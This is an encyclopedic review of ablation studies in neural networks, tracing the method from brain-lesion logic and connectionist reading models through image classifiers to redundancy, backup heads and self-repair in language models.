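# Ablation studies in neural networks and their model in brain lesion experiments

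## Lesion experiments in brains and the first damaged networks, to 2017

An ablation study of an artificial neural network disables part of a trained network and measures what the network then does worse. Researchers treat the loss as evidence of what the disabled part did. The method is modeled on the study of brain damage, one of the oldest methods in neuroscience, and researchers who apply it to networks use "lesion" and "ablation" almost interchangeably. Richard Meyes and colleagues set out the analogy as a research method in 2019, but psychologists had been damaging networks since the 1970s, and by the 1990s they were arguing over how much they could conclude from the damage. Engineers also use "ablation study" for a different practice, in which they retrain a system without one of its components to justify including it. Retraining gives the system a chance to learn to compensate for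 the missing component, which a network damaged after training doesn't get.

### Inferring function from damage

When a patient fails at some task after damage to a region of the brain, neuroscientists infer that the task needed that region. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who could say little besides the syllable "tan", though he seemed to understand much of what people said to him. The autopsy showed damage to the left frontal lobe, and Broca concluded that this part of the brain was necessary for producing speech.

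The case is weak on its own, because speaking may be harder than understanding, and then damage anywhere in a single language system would impair speech first. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a bad knee who can walk but not run. This does not show that the knee plays no part in walking.

In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients with roughly the opposite problem. They spoke fluently but often nonsensically, and they understood little. Their damage was further back, in the left temporal lobe. A difference in difficulty between speaking and understanding cannot explain both sets of patients, because if speaking were harder, Wernicke's patients should have lost it first. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs task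 X but not Y, and damage to another impairs Y but not X. For much of the twentieth century they took it as the best behavioural evidence that two tasks depend on separate modules.

Real patients are usually worse at both tasks, which makes it easier for damage to a single system to look like a double dissociation. In Bullinaria's example in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, tasks X and Y draw on one shared resource. As damage increases, performance on Y drops early and then levels off, while performance on X holds up for longer and then collapses. A mildly damaged patient therefore does better on X than on Y, and a severely damaged patient does better on Y than on X. However, the mildly damaged patient beats the other on both tasks, whereas a strong double dissociation requires each patient to beat the other on one of them.

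Lesions are also hard to interpret because damage has effects far from where it occurs, which neurologists call diaschisis. The primary visual cortex, V1, is the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which other visual areas retained between 20% and 80% of their earlier activity after damage to V1. If a patient with V1 damage can no longer recognise a face, the behaviour alone does not show whether the missing computation belongs to V1 or to an intact area that now gets too little input.

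### What ablating a unit means

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. A unit takes the numbers that earlier units output, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f. The result is the unit's activation for that input:

aᵢ = f(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of an earlier unit j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to i. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, a unit is one filter together with the map of activations it produces. The filter is a small pattern of weights applied at every position in the image. Each layer of a transformer, the type behind today's language models, has several attention heads, which move information between positions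 in a text. Each head and each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later heads and layers take as input.

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation and leaving everything else alone. The effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on the current input, averages 4 over a dataset, and feeds a later unit through a weight of 2, so it contributes 10 before ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes the contribution. Mean ablation sets it to the dataset average, which reduces the contribution to 8. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input. If that activation is 3, the contribution is 6.

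These replacements test slightly different things. If a unit's value stays close to 4 for every input, the unit carries almost no information about the input. Setting it to zero still takes about 8 away from the later unit's sum, which alone may hurt performance. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the variation. Resample ablation uses a value the network produces for a different input. All three methods also work on heads and whole layers.

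Experimenters can control damage to a network more closely than damage to a brain. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked vessel fed, while a programmer can delete a single connection and restore it by reloading the saved weights. The experiment can also be repeated many times, which is impossible with a patient's injury. Malharin and colleagues trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and damaged all hundred "simulated patients" at eight levels of severity. But precise damage does not prevent diaschisis, since every later unit still receives altered input, and later parts of the network may still offset the loss.

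### Damaged reading networks

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Speech systems of the time consisted of components that engineers had designed separately. The engineers knew what each component was for, but not how much it contributed to the whole. Newell proposed removing a component and observing how well the system worked without it. This only works if the system degrades gracefully, meaning that it still runs, but less well, with a component missing.

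Neural networks tend to degrade gracefully because they spread their processing over many units. They also lack labelled components, so researchers had to use damage to learn what the parts did as well as how much they mattered. In an early example from 1986, described by Plaut and Shallice in *Deep dyslexia* (1993), Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to turn 20 three-letter words into patterns of meaning through 20 intermediate units. When they removed those units one at a time, only 1.4% of the responses were wrong, but 59% of the wrong responses were the exact meaning of another word, which tended to resemble the correct one in spelling or meaning.

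This looked like deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. A patient may read RIVER as "ocean", and nearly all such patients also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals". Theories drawn as boxes and arrows had trouble explaining why the two kinds of error went together. In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice built a larger network to find out why. It had 28 letter units, 40 intermediate units and 68 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units had connections to and from the meaning units. After training the network on 40 short words, Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and ran every word through the damaged network. They counted a response only if the resulting pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly further from every other word's.

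Damage anywhere except the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units produced both visual and semantic errors at rates above chance. Those connections resisted damage best. Visual errors tended to be more common after damage near the letter units, and semantic errors after damage near the meaning units.

The clean-up circuit explains this. It pulls a rough first pattern towards the nearest learned meaning, as a ball rolls to the bottom of the nearest basin. CAT and COT start from similar patterns because their spellings are similar, but in the intact network they roll into different basins. Damage shifts the borders of the basins, so CAT can end up in the one for COT. Damage to the part that handles meaning can therefore cause a visual error, so in this network the two symptoms did not imply two injuries.

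Hinton and Shallice also found an effect that depended on one network's particular weights, which should worry anyone who interprets single lesions. When they cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still got 75% of food words right, against 34% for the next best category. They then trained a second copy of the network from different random starting weights and made the same cut. The effect disappeared, so neither the design nor the vocabulary explained it. In a patient, the first result might well be taken as evidence of a food module.

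### A double dissociation without modules

Two patients with dyslexia form a strong double dissociation. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The standard inference is that each type of word relies on some machinery of its own. Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that cast doubt on that inference. It pronounced 20 concrete and 20 abstract words via their meanings, and the only systematic difference between the two types was that concrete words averaged 18.2 features of meaning and abstract words 4.7.

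Cutting connections on the direct route from letters to meaning hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up circuit hurt concrete words more. A concrete word has many features that support one another, so the clean-up circuit helps it a lot and can make up for a poor signal from the letters. An abstract word gets little help from the clean-up circuit and depends on the direct route, so it loses less when the circuit is damaged. Reading either type of word involves both routes. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) concluded that, in general, such specialisation need not correspond in any transparent way to the network's structure. He also found that lesions of equal size had different effects, which makes a single patient a poor basis for a theory.

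Plaut and Shallice asked whether they had simply built the result in, and answered "yes, but not simply". They based the difference in features on independent evidence that people find it easier to say things about concrete words, but they did not specify how that difference would change the effects of damage.

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater raised a different objection, about network size. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they trained a network to copy eight binary digits, but to flip the last three whenever the first four were all ones or all zeros. The network had 16 units in its middle, or "hidden", layer. Removing one of them caused errors on 0.9% of the ordinary patterns and 50% of the exceptions. Removing a different one caused errors on 50% of the ordinary patterns and 25% of the exceptions. Although removing single units produced a double dissociation,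 Bullinaria and Chater did not think that such units performed any identifiable function on their own, only that each had a large influence in a small network.

When they moved to larger networks, in work published in 1995, the double dissociations disappeared. Damage still impaired exceptions before rules, but it no longer impaired rules before exceptions. Bullinaria later showed why by comparing each contribution wᵢⱼaⱼ with the total reaching an output unit. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were far larger than the total because others of opposite sign cancelled them, so losing one could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large relative to the total. He advised using tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units that the task requires.

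This counts against Plaut less than it seems to. Plaut's clean-up and hidden layers had only ten units each, which is small by Bullinaria's standard, but Bullinaria did not dismiss the result as an artefact of size. He accepted that the two damaged sites contribute differently to the two types of word, and thought the remaining disagreement was over whether to call them modules. He also found an exception to his own rule. If irregular items appear in training about thirty times as often as regular ones, frequency protects the irregular items about as much as regularity protects the rest, and a large distributed network can then show a strong double dissociation after different kinds and amounts of damage. This balance is delicate but perhaps not unnatural, since irregular words tend to survive in a language only if people use them often.

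The kind of damage can matter as much as its location. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a small network to form English past tenses. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, the network got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. With all its connections intact but the regular ending missing from 60% of its training examples, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. These are not strictly ablations, because the damage came before the learning, but the double dissociation is as clear as any seen in patients, and the network has no separate part for either type of verb.

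Malharin and colleagues returned to Plaut's question in 2024 with a simpler network, which had letter units, meaning units and no hidden layer. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings was on average worse for abstract words, but at every severity some of the hundred copies of the network showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the meaning units was worse for concrete words nearly every time. The second finding is more informative, because a consistent bias across a hundred copies is harder to attribute to chance. A hundred noisy results will usually include a few that reverse the average effect, and *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* explains apparent double dissociations in a single network in the same way, as the tails of a bell curve. Chater eventually concluded that double dissociation cannot, as a general principle, reliably uncover cognitive structure,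 and that each case must be judged alongside other evidence.

### A chip with a known design

In all these disputes, nobody had an agreed description of how the damaged system worked. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose a system that has one, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors in a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as they would an animal's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still booted.

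Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game when removed. By the usual logic of lesion experiments, such a transistor is necessary for that game but not for the other two, so one that stopped only Donkey Kong might be called a Donkey Kong transistor.

No transistor on this chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Each is part of some elementary circuit, such as an adder, which sums binary digits. If Donkey Kong needs that circuit to boot and the other two games do not, the lesion will look specific to Donkey Kong, but only because of which three games were tested. A fourth game could easily need the same circuit. The transistor is causally necessary, since the game fails without it, but this does not show that the transistor's function has anything to do with the game.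 Jonas and Kording call what can be learned from the lesion "incredibly superficial".

The chip was well suited to lesion experiments because it is deterministic, it cannot reorganise itself after an injury as a brain can, and the experimenters could remove its smallest parts one by one. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have told them more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step, because a failure would then have pointed to that operation. Disabling larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. They did not consider this understanding, because knowing where a function is located does not explain how the circuit carries it out.

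## Meyes and colleagues remove units from image classifiers, 2018–2020

Unlike Jonas and Kording's chip, image classifiers have units that look meaningful on their own. Some respond mainly to dogs, others to wheels or beds. Ablation directly tests whether the network relies on these units to recognise those things, because removing a unit that matters should make recognition worse. In 2018 two groups ran that test and drew opposite conclusions.

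### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, began by measuring how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ) / (μₘₐₓ + μ₋ₘₐₓ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ₋ₘₐₓ is its average activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

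They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.095, almost no relationship. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced nearly all of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how a network works.

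They also found that setting units to their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero. This is surprising because mean ablation preserves the constant part of a unit's contribution. A likely reason is that many units in these networks output zero on most images. A unit that outputs 0 on nine images and 10 on the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never produces.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. They worked partly with AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. The overall drop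 was small because a 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

With 365 classes, almost any damage might hit one of them hard by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions. The activations of a layer's units can be treated as coordinates, with one axis per unit. The researchers rotated these axes at random, which made each new axis a mixture of many units. They then set one of the new coordinates to zero, rotated everything back and ran the rest of the network. Removing a unit harmed its worst-hit class more than removing a random mixture did, so the specific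 damage was not just an effect of picking the worst of many classes.

In these experiments, a unit's selectivity predicted how badly its removal would hurt the worst-hit class, but was less good at predicting which class that would be. A simple classifier that used each unit's selectivity for every class identified the worst-hit class for 38% of the units in networks it had not seen. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but a researcher who sees a unit respond to beds should still check which classes its removal hurts.

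Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, thought that ablation could not show whether networks need selective units. It removes a unit from a network that was trained with the unit present, so a large drop in accuracy does not show that the network needed to learn a unit of that kind. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other units may do the same job. They instead changed the training objective to reward or penalise selectivity. In ResNet18, a classifier with 18 layers, a penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a second network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. They also checked whether the penalty had merely shifted selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, and found that it had fallen there too.

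These results are consistent with the finding about the bed unit. That copy of AlexNet depended on the unit to recognise bedrooms, but a network trained differently might recognise them equally well without such a unit.

### Single units and pairs in a small network

Neuroscientists had used ablation to map features of the outside world onto areas of the cortex. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) asked whether it would reveal a similar organisation in artificial networks. Their first network was tiny, with an input for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and an output for each digit. It classified 94.64% of the images correctly. They removed a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero. The network had no biases, so the unit's total input was then zero for every image.

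Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, with the errors spread over several digits. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so the network must have failed on most of the 1s. Removing unit 6 reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points. This suggests that some units are important for many digits, some mainly for one, and some hardly matter.

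Unit 3 is harder to interpret. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. The unit may have been causing the network to misclassify some 5s. Or the damaged network may just answer "5" too often, which raises its accuracy on real 5s and lowers it on other digits. Distinguishing these explanations requires counting how often the network wrongly answers "5", which accuracy on each digit doesn't show.

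Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs. For more than half of the 6s, the network classified the image correctly with either unit 12 or unit 19 removed, but misclassified it with both removed. An experimenter who removed only one unit at a time would have concluded that neither was needed to classify these images. Meyes and colleagues took such results as evidence of redundancy, though the two units need not perform the same function. If the score for "6" leads the next best answer by 5, and each removal reduces the lead by 3, then only the double removal changes the answer. Removing units 5 and 10 together further improved classification of the digit 5.

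Ablating every unit in a large network is slow, so it would be useful to recognise the important ones in advance. Meyes and colleagues examined 400 units across 20 networks and compared each unit's incoming weights before and after training. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks two sets of numbers together to see whether one tends to be larger. Removing units whose weights had changed more tended to do more harm, and the size of the weights alone did not explain this. The test may find little change if training makes some weights much more positive and others equally more negative, because the ranks can balance out.

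It is doubtful how far these results apply to networks in general, mainly because this network is small, of the kind Bullinaria had warned about. Removing unit 12 lowered its overall accuracy by 44.5 points, whereas removing any single unit in the layers tested in Zhou's AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

The study also had no random-direction baseline. It shows that removing unit 19 hurt classification of the digit 1, but not that unit 19 was more closely tied to that digit than an arbitrary mixture of the 20 units. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recommended a similar comparison between removing single units that respond to a feature and removing mixtures of units that represent it, to see which does more damage to the classification of images containing that feature.

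### Removing filters from VGG-19

The second network in the 2019 study, VGG-19, was far larger. It is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Meyes and colleagues removed between 1% and 25% of the filters in one layer at a time, choosing filters that were similar to one another. This makes sense if similar filters can stand in for each other, since removing only one might then have little effect. Some layers mattered far more than others.

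The paper refers to layers such as 33 and 46, but VGG-19 has only 16 convolutional layers. The numbers appear to be positions in a software list. In *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, part of the widely used programming library PyTorch, each convolution in this version of the network takes up three places, one for the convolution and two for the operations that follow it. Each pooling step, which shrinks the maps, takes up one. Counting from zero, the convolutions are at positions 0, 3, 7, 10, 14 and so on up to 49, and every layer number the paper mentions is one of these positions. On this count, "layer 33" is the 11th convolutional layer and "layer 46" is the 15th.

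The code also bears on whether the removed filters were really silent. Meyes and colleagues set a filter's weights and bias to zero, but in this version of VGG-19 the filter's output then goes through batch normalization, which rescales it. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, give the operation for a trained network as

y = γ(x − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε) + β

where x is the filter's output at one position in the image, E[x] and Var[x] are the mean and variance of that output as estimated during training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. With the filter's weights and bias at zero, x is zero everywhere, but the stored mean is still there. The result is

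y = β − γE[x] / √(Var[x] + ε)

The next operation replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If the stored mean is −2, the square root is 2, γ is 1 and β is 0.5, then y is 1.5, and the "removed" filter passes 1.5 to the next layer at every position of every image. Its output no longer carries any information about the image, but it is not zero.

This is an inference from the formula and the paper's description of the method. It would be wrong if the experiment's code also set γ and β to zero, or set the filter's final output to zero. If it is right, the VGG-19 experiments replaced each filter's output with a constant that could be well above its usual value, and some of the harm may have come from that constant. Morcos and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing activations directly instead of changing the weights.

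Meyes and colleagues then tested whether a damaged VGG-19 could recover if they trained it again, which they called recovery training. They sampled the filters to remove with replacement, so they could draw the same filter more than once, and the damage grew more slowly than the number of draws. Even after they removed about 80% of a layer's filters, retraining brought the network back to within 4 percentage points of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

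Retraining changes the weights, so the recovery shows that the damaged network could learn the task again, but not that spare copies of the lost filters were in use before the damage. The recovery resembles a patient relearning to speak after a stroke, but it may mean only that the layer had more filters than the task requires. Training a network from scratch with a fifth as many filters in that layer would test this.

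### Before and after the 2019 paper

Meyes and colleagues presented an existing practice under the name "ablation." Psychologists had damaged neural network models of reading decades earlier, and Morcos and colleagues had published ablations of single units, also using that term, the year before.

The same group had already made the comparison with the brain in an earlier paper. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a network that guides a robot as it moves a metal loop along a bent wire without letting the two touch. They trained the network from scratch five times, divided its second-to-last layer into ten groups of units, and removed each group in turn. The effects of the removals fell into six clusters, and each cluster included groups from at least four of the five training runs. Lillian and colleagues concluded that similar functional regions form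 each time the network learns the task. No single removal destroyed the robot's ability to perform an action, which they compared to the brain's resistance to damage.

The evidence for functional regions is weaker than it looks. Each removal shifted the robot's movement in one direction regardless of the image. Zero ablation also removes a group's average contribution, so removing a group that usually pushes the robot left will make the robot veer right, even if the group has no specialised role. Mean ablation would have kept the average push and shown what else, if anything, the group contributed.

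Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, addressed some weaknesses of the 2019 experiments. They trained three convolutional networks, one on digits, one on handwritten Japanese characters and one on pictures of clothing. Each had three convolutional layers of 64 filters and two further layers of 512 units. They removed a random half of the units in a layer and repeated this 100 times, so that no result depended on a single random selection. The networks' performance fell little when they removed fewer units.

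In the digit network, removing units impaired recognition of 7s most and 3s least. Meyes and colleagues suggested that the network uses more of its capacity for 7s or represents 3s more redundantly. The ablation results fit both explanations, although these are quite different accounts of how the network works.

Meyes and colleagues also removed units one at a time and compared three possible measures of a unit's importance: how strongly it responds, how selective it is by Morcos's formula, and how much its removal changes accuracy. Units that stood out on one measure often did not stand out on another, and they concluded that no single measure is enough. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker because it rests largely on comparing coloured maps of the units by eye. Meyes and colleagues also acknowledged that ablating one unit cannot show whether it is important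 in itself or merely lies on an important path through the network. Neurologists face the same difficulty with diaschisis.

The group later applied the method to transformers. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) damaged three networks that find objects in photographs, draw boxes around them and label them. They set between 5% and 50% of the weights in one type of component to zero, with 100 random selections at each level. DETR, the oldest of the three networks, was the most fragile, while DINO, the newest, lost the least performance. DETR has an encoder, which processes the whole image, and a decoder, which picks out the objects. Removing half of the weights in the encoder's attention layers lowered DETR's score for placing boxes by 39 points and its score for labelling by 29.

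Hütten and colleagues had expected the encoder to be the least sensitive of the DETR components they tested. DETR's developers had removed the whole encoder before training and lost only 3.9 points on a standard measure of detection. The two studies used different scores, so their losses cannot be compared directly. Still, the trained network relied heavily on its encoder, even though a network can largely learn to do without one. Leavitt and Morcos had warned about this kind of mismatch.

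In one case, Hütten and colleagues ran both kinds of test, on DINO's content queries, the set of learned numbers its decoder starts from. Setting all the queries to zero in the trained network did no harm and raised the labelling score by 1.15 points. They then trained DINO again with the queries fixed at zero. This version scored 81.08% for placing boxes and 86.9% for labelling, compared with 81.63% and 85.45% for a version trained with the queries. The trained network did not need the queries, and a new one could learn the task about as well without them. Hütten and colleagues think the queries help early in training and that the network later stops using them.

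## Redundancy and compensation, 2022–2026

When removing a part does no harm, as with DINO's queries, the part may do nothing, or something else in the network may be able to do the same job. Suppose a network scores 100 if at least one of units A and B is present and 10 if neither is. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 90 points. Single ablations would therefore give each unit an importance of zero, even though the network fails without at least one of them.

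The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members, handles this case better. Start with no units, add them one at a time, and record how much each raises the score. If A comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 100 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, the reverse happens. Averaged over the two orders, each unit is worth 45. In general, the value of unit i is

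φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of units that excludes i, |S| is the number of units in that set, n is the total number of units, and v(S) is the score with only the units in S present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The values always add up to the difference in score between the intact network and one with every unit removed, which is 90 here. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compare the units to players in an orchestra. Each string player has a small value because the others cover for a missing one, but the sum of the section's values can be large.

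If removing two units together lowers performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, that does not necessarily mean the units duplicate each other. One may respond to a dog's fur and the other to its ears. As with the pairs that Meyes and colleagues removed in 2019, the network's answer may change only when the total evidence falls below a threshold.

### A second lesion that restores play

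Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined lesions in a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network receives 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game and chooses among six actions. Its average score was 337, which is better than random play (148) but far below the human score (1,652).

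The first lesions each removed a single neuron or a single connection. Removing neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than any other lesion. This is odd because removing neuron 0 also removes that connection, along with ten others.

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input neuron, labelled −4, excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. In the intact network, this inhibition keeps neuron 0 weaker than the neurons for other actions. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes the strongest, and the player sits still and gets shot. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well leaves nothing to excite neuron 0, and play recovers. Removing neuron 0 cuts both connections, so it does little harm.

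Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect. They first described it in cats, and one theory is that it results from changes in inhibition between competing brain regions. The Space Invaders network's weights never changed during the experiment, so it recovered without relearning.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 and its self-connection had the highest values. Cutting only the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 made no difference, but that connection had a large negative value because it makes the network freeze in any combination that lacks the self-connection. The high value of neuron 0 is harder to explain, since by the same mechanism removing the whole neuron should be harmless. The Shapley values indicated which elements to investigate, but the experimenters had to examine the activity of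 particular neurons to find out what was happening.

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of parts. For 19 neurons, that is 2¹⁹, or 524,288 combinations. For the 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2 small, it is about 2 × 10⁴³. Sampling orders in which to remove the heads makes the number manageable, but 1,000 orders would still take about 144,000 ablations, each run over a whole test set. To study pairs of connections in their tiny network, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to cut the number of orders to 100. Guessing which units are important from their activity would take less computation but would be unreliable. In a network trained to continue a chaotic series of numbers, Fakhar and colleagues found a unit that contributed a lot to the output even though its activity barely fluctuated.

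### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers found redundancy in language models while looking for something else. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers compared the two names' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The logit for the right name was higher by 3.56 on average.

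Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserved information about the grammar but removed information about which name was repeated.

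Ablating all three name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, now supplied the right name. Before the ablation, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied "John".

Backup heads make circuits harder to describe. If a model has two separate circuits for a task, a description of only one can match the model's performance and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or were all of one type. When the researchers searched for the worst case, however, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09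 apart (87% of the original value), which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is better evidence than the rise alone, because it shows that the damaged model's answer depended on the change in the backup heads' outputs.

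Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. Given a random backup head and a random other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure averaged 40%, no better than guessing. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method needs far fewer runs than a Shapley analysis, but the experimenter must know in advance which parts to remove.

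### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero, which pushes a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to the compensation in GPT-2.

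McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by substituting that layer's output on other prompts. They did this for both attention layers and MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. They then compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated.

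For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less harm than its direct effect suggested, even though ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

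At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers opposing the answer less, and hardly any came from attention layers taking over.

### Rescaling and anti-erasure

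Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when only one head is missing. They defined it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

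Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training text, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the ablation even raised the logit. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two partial ones.

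The first is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains is amplified. With later components held fixed, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values.

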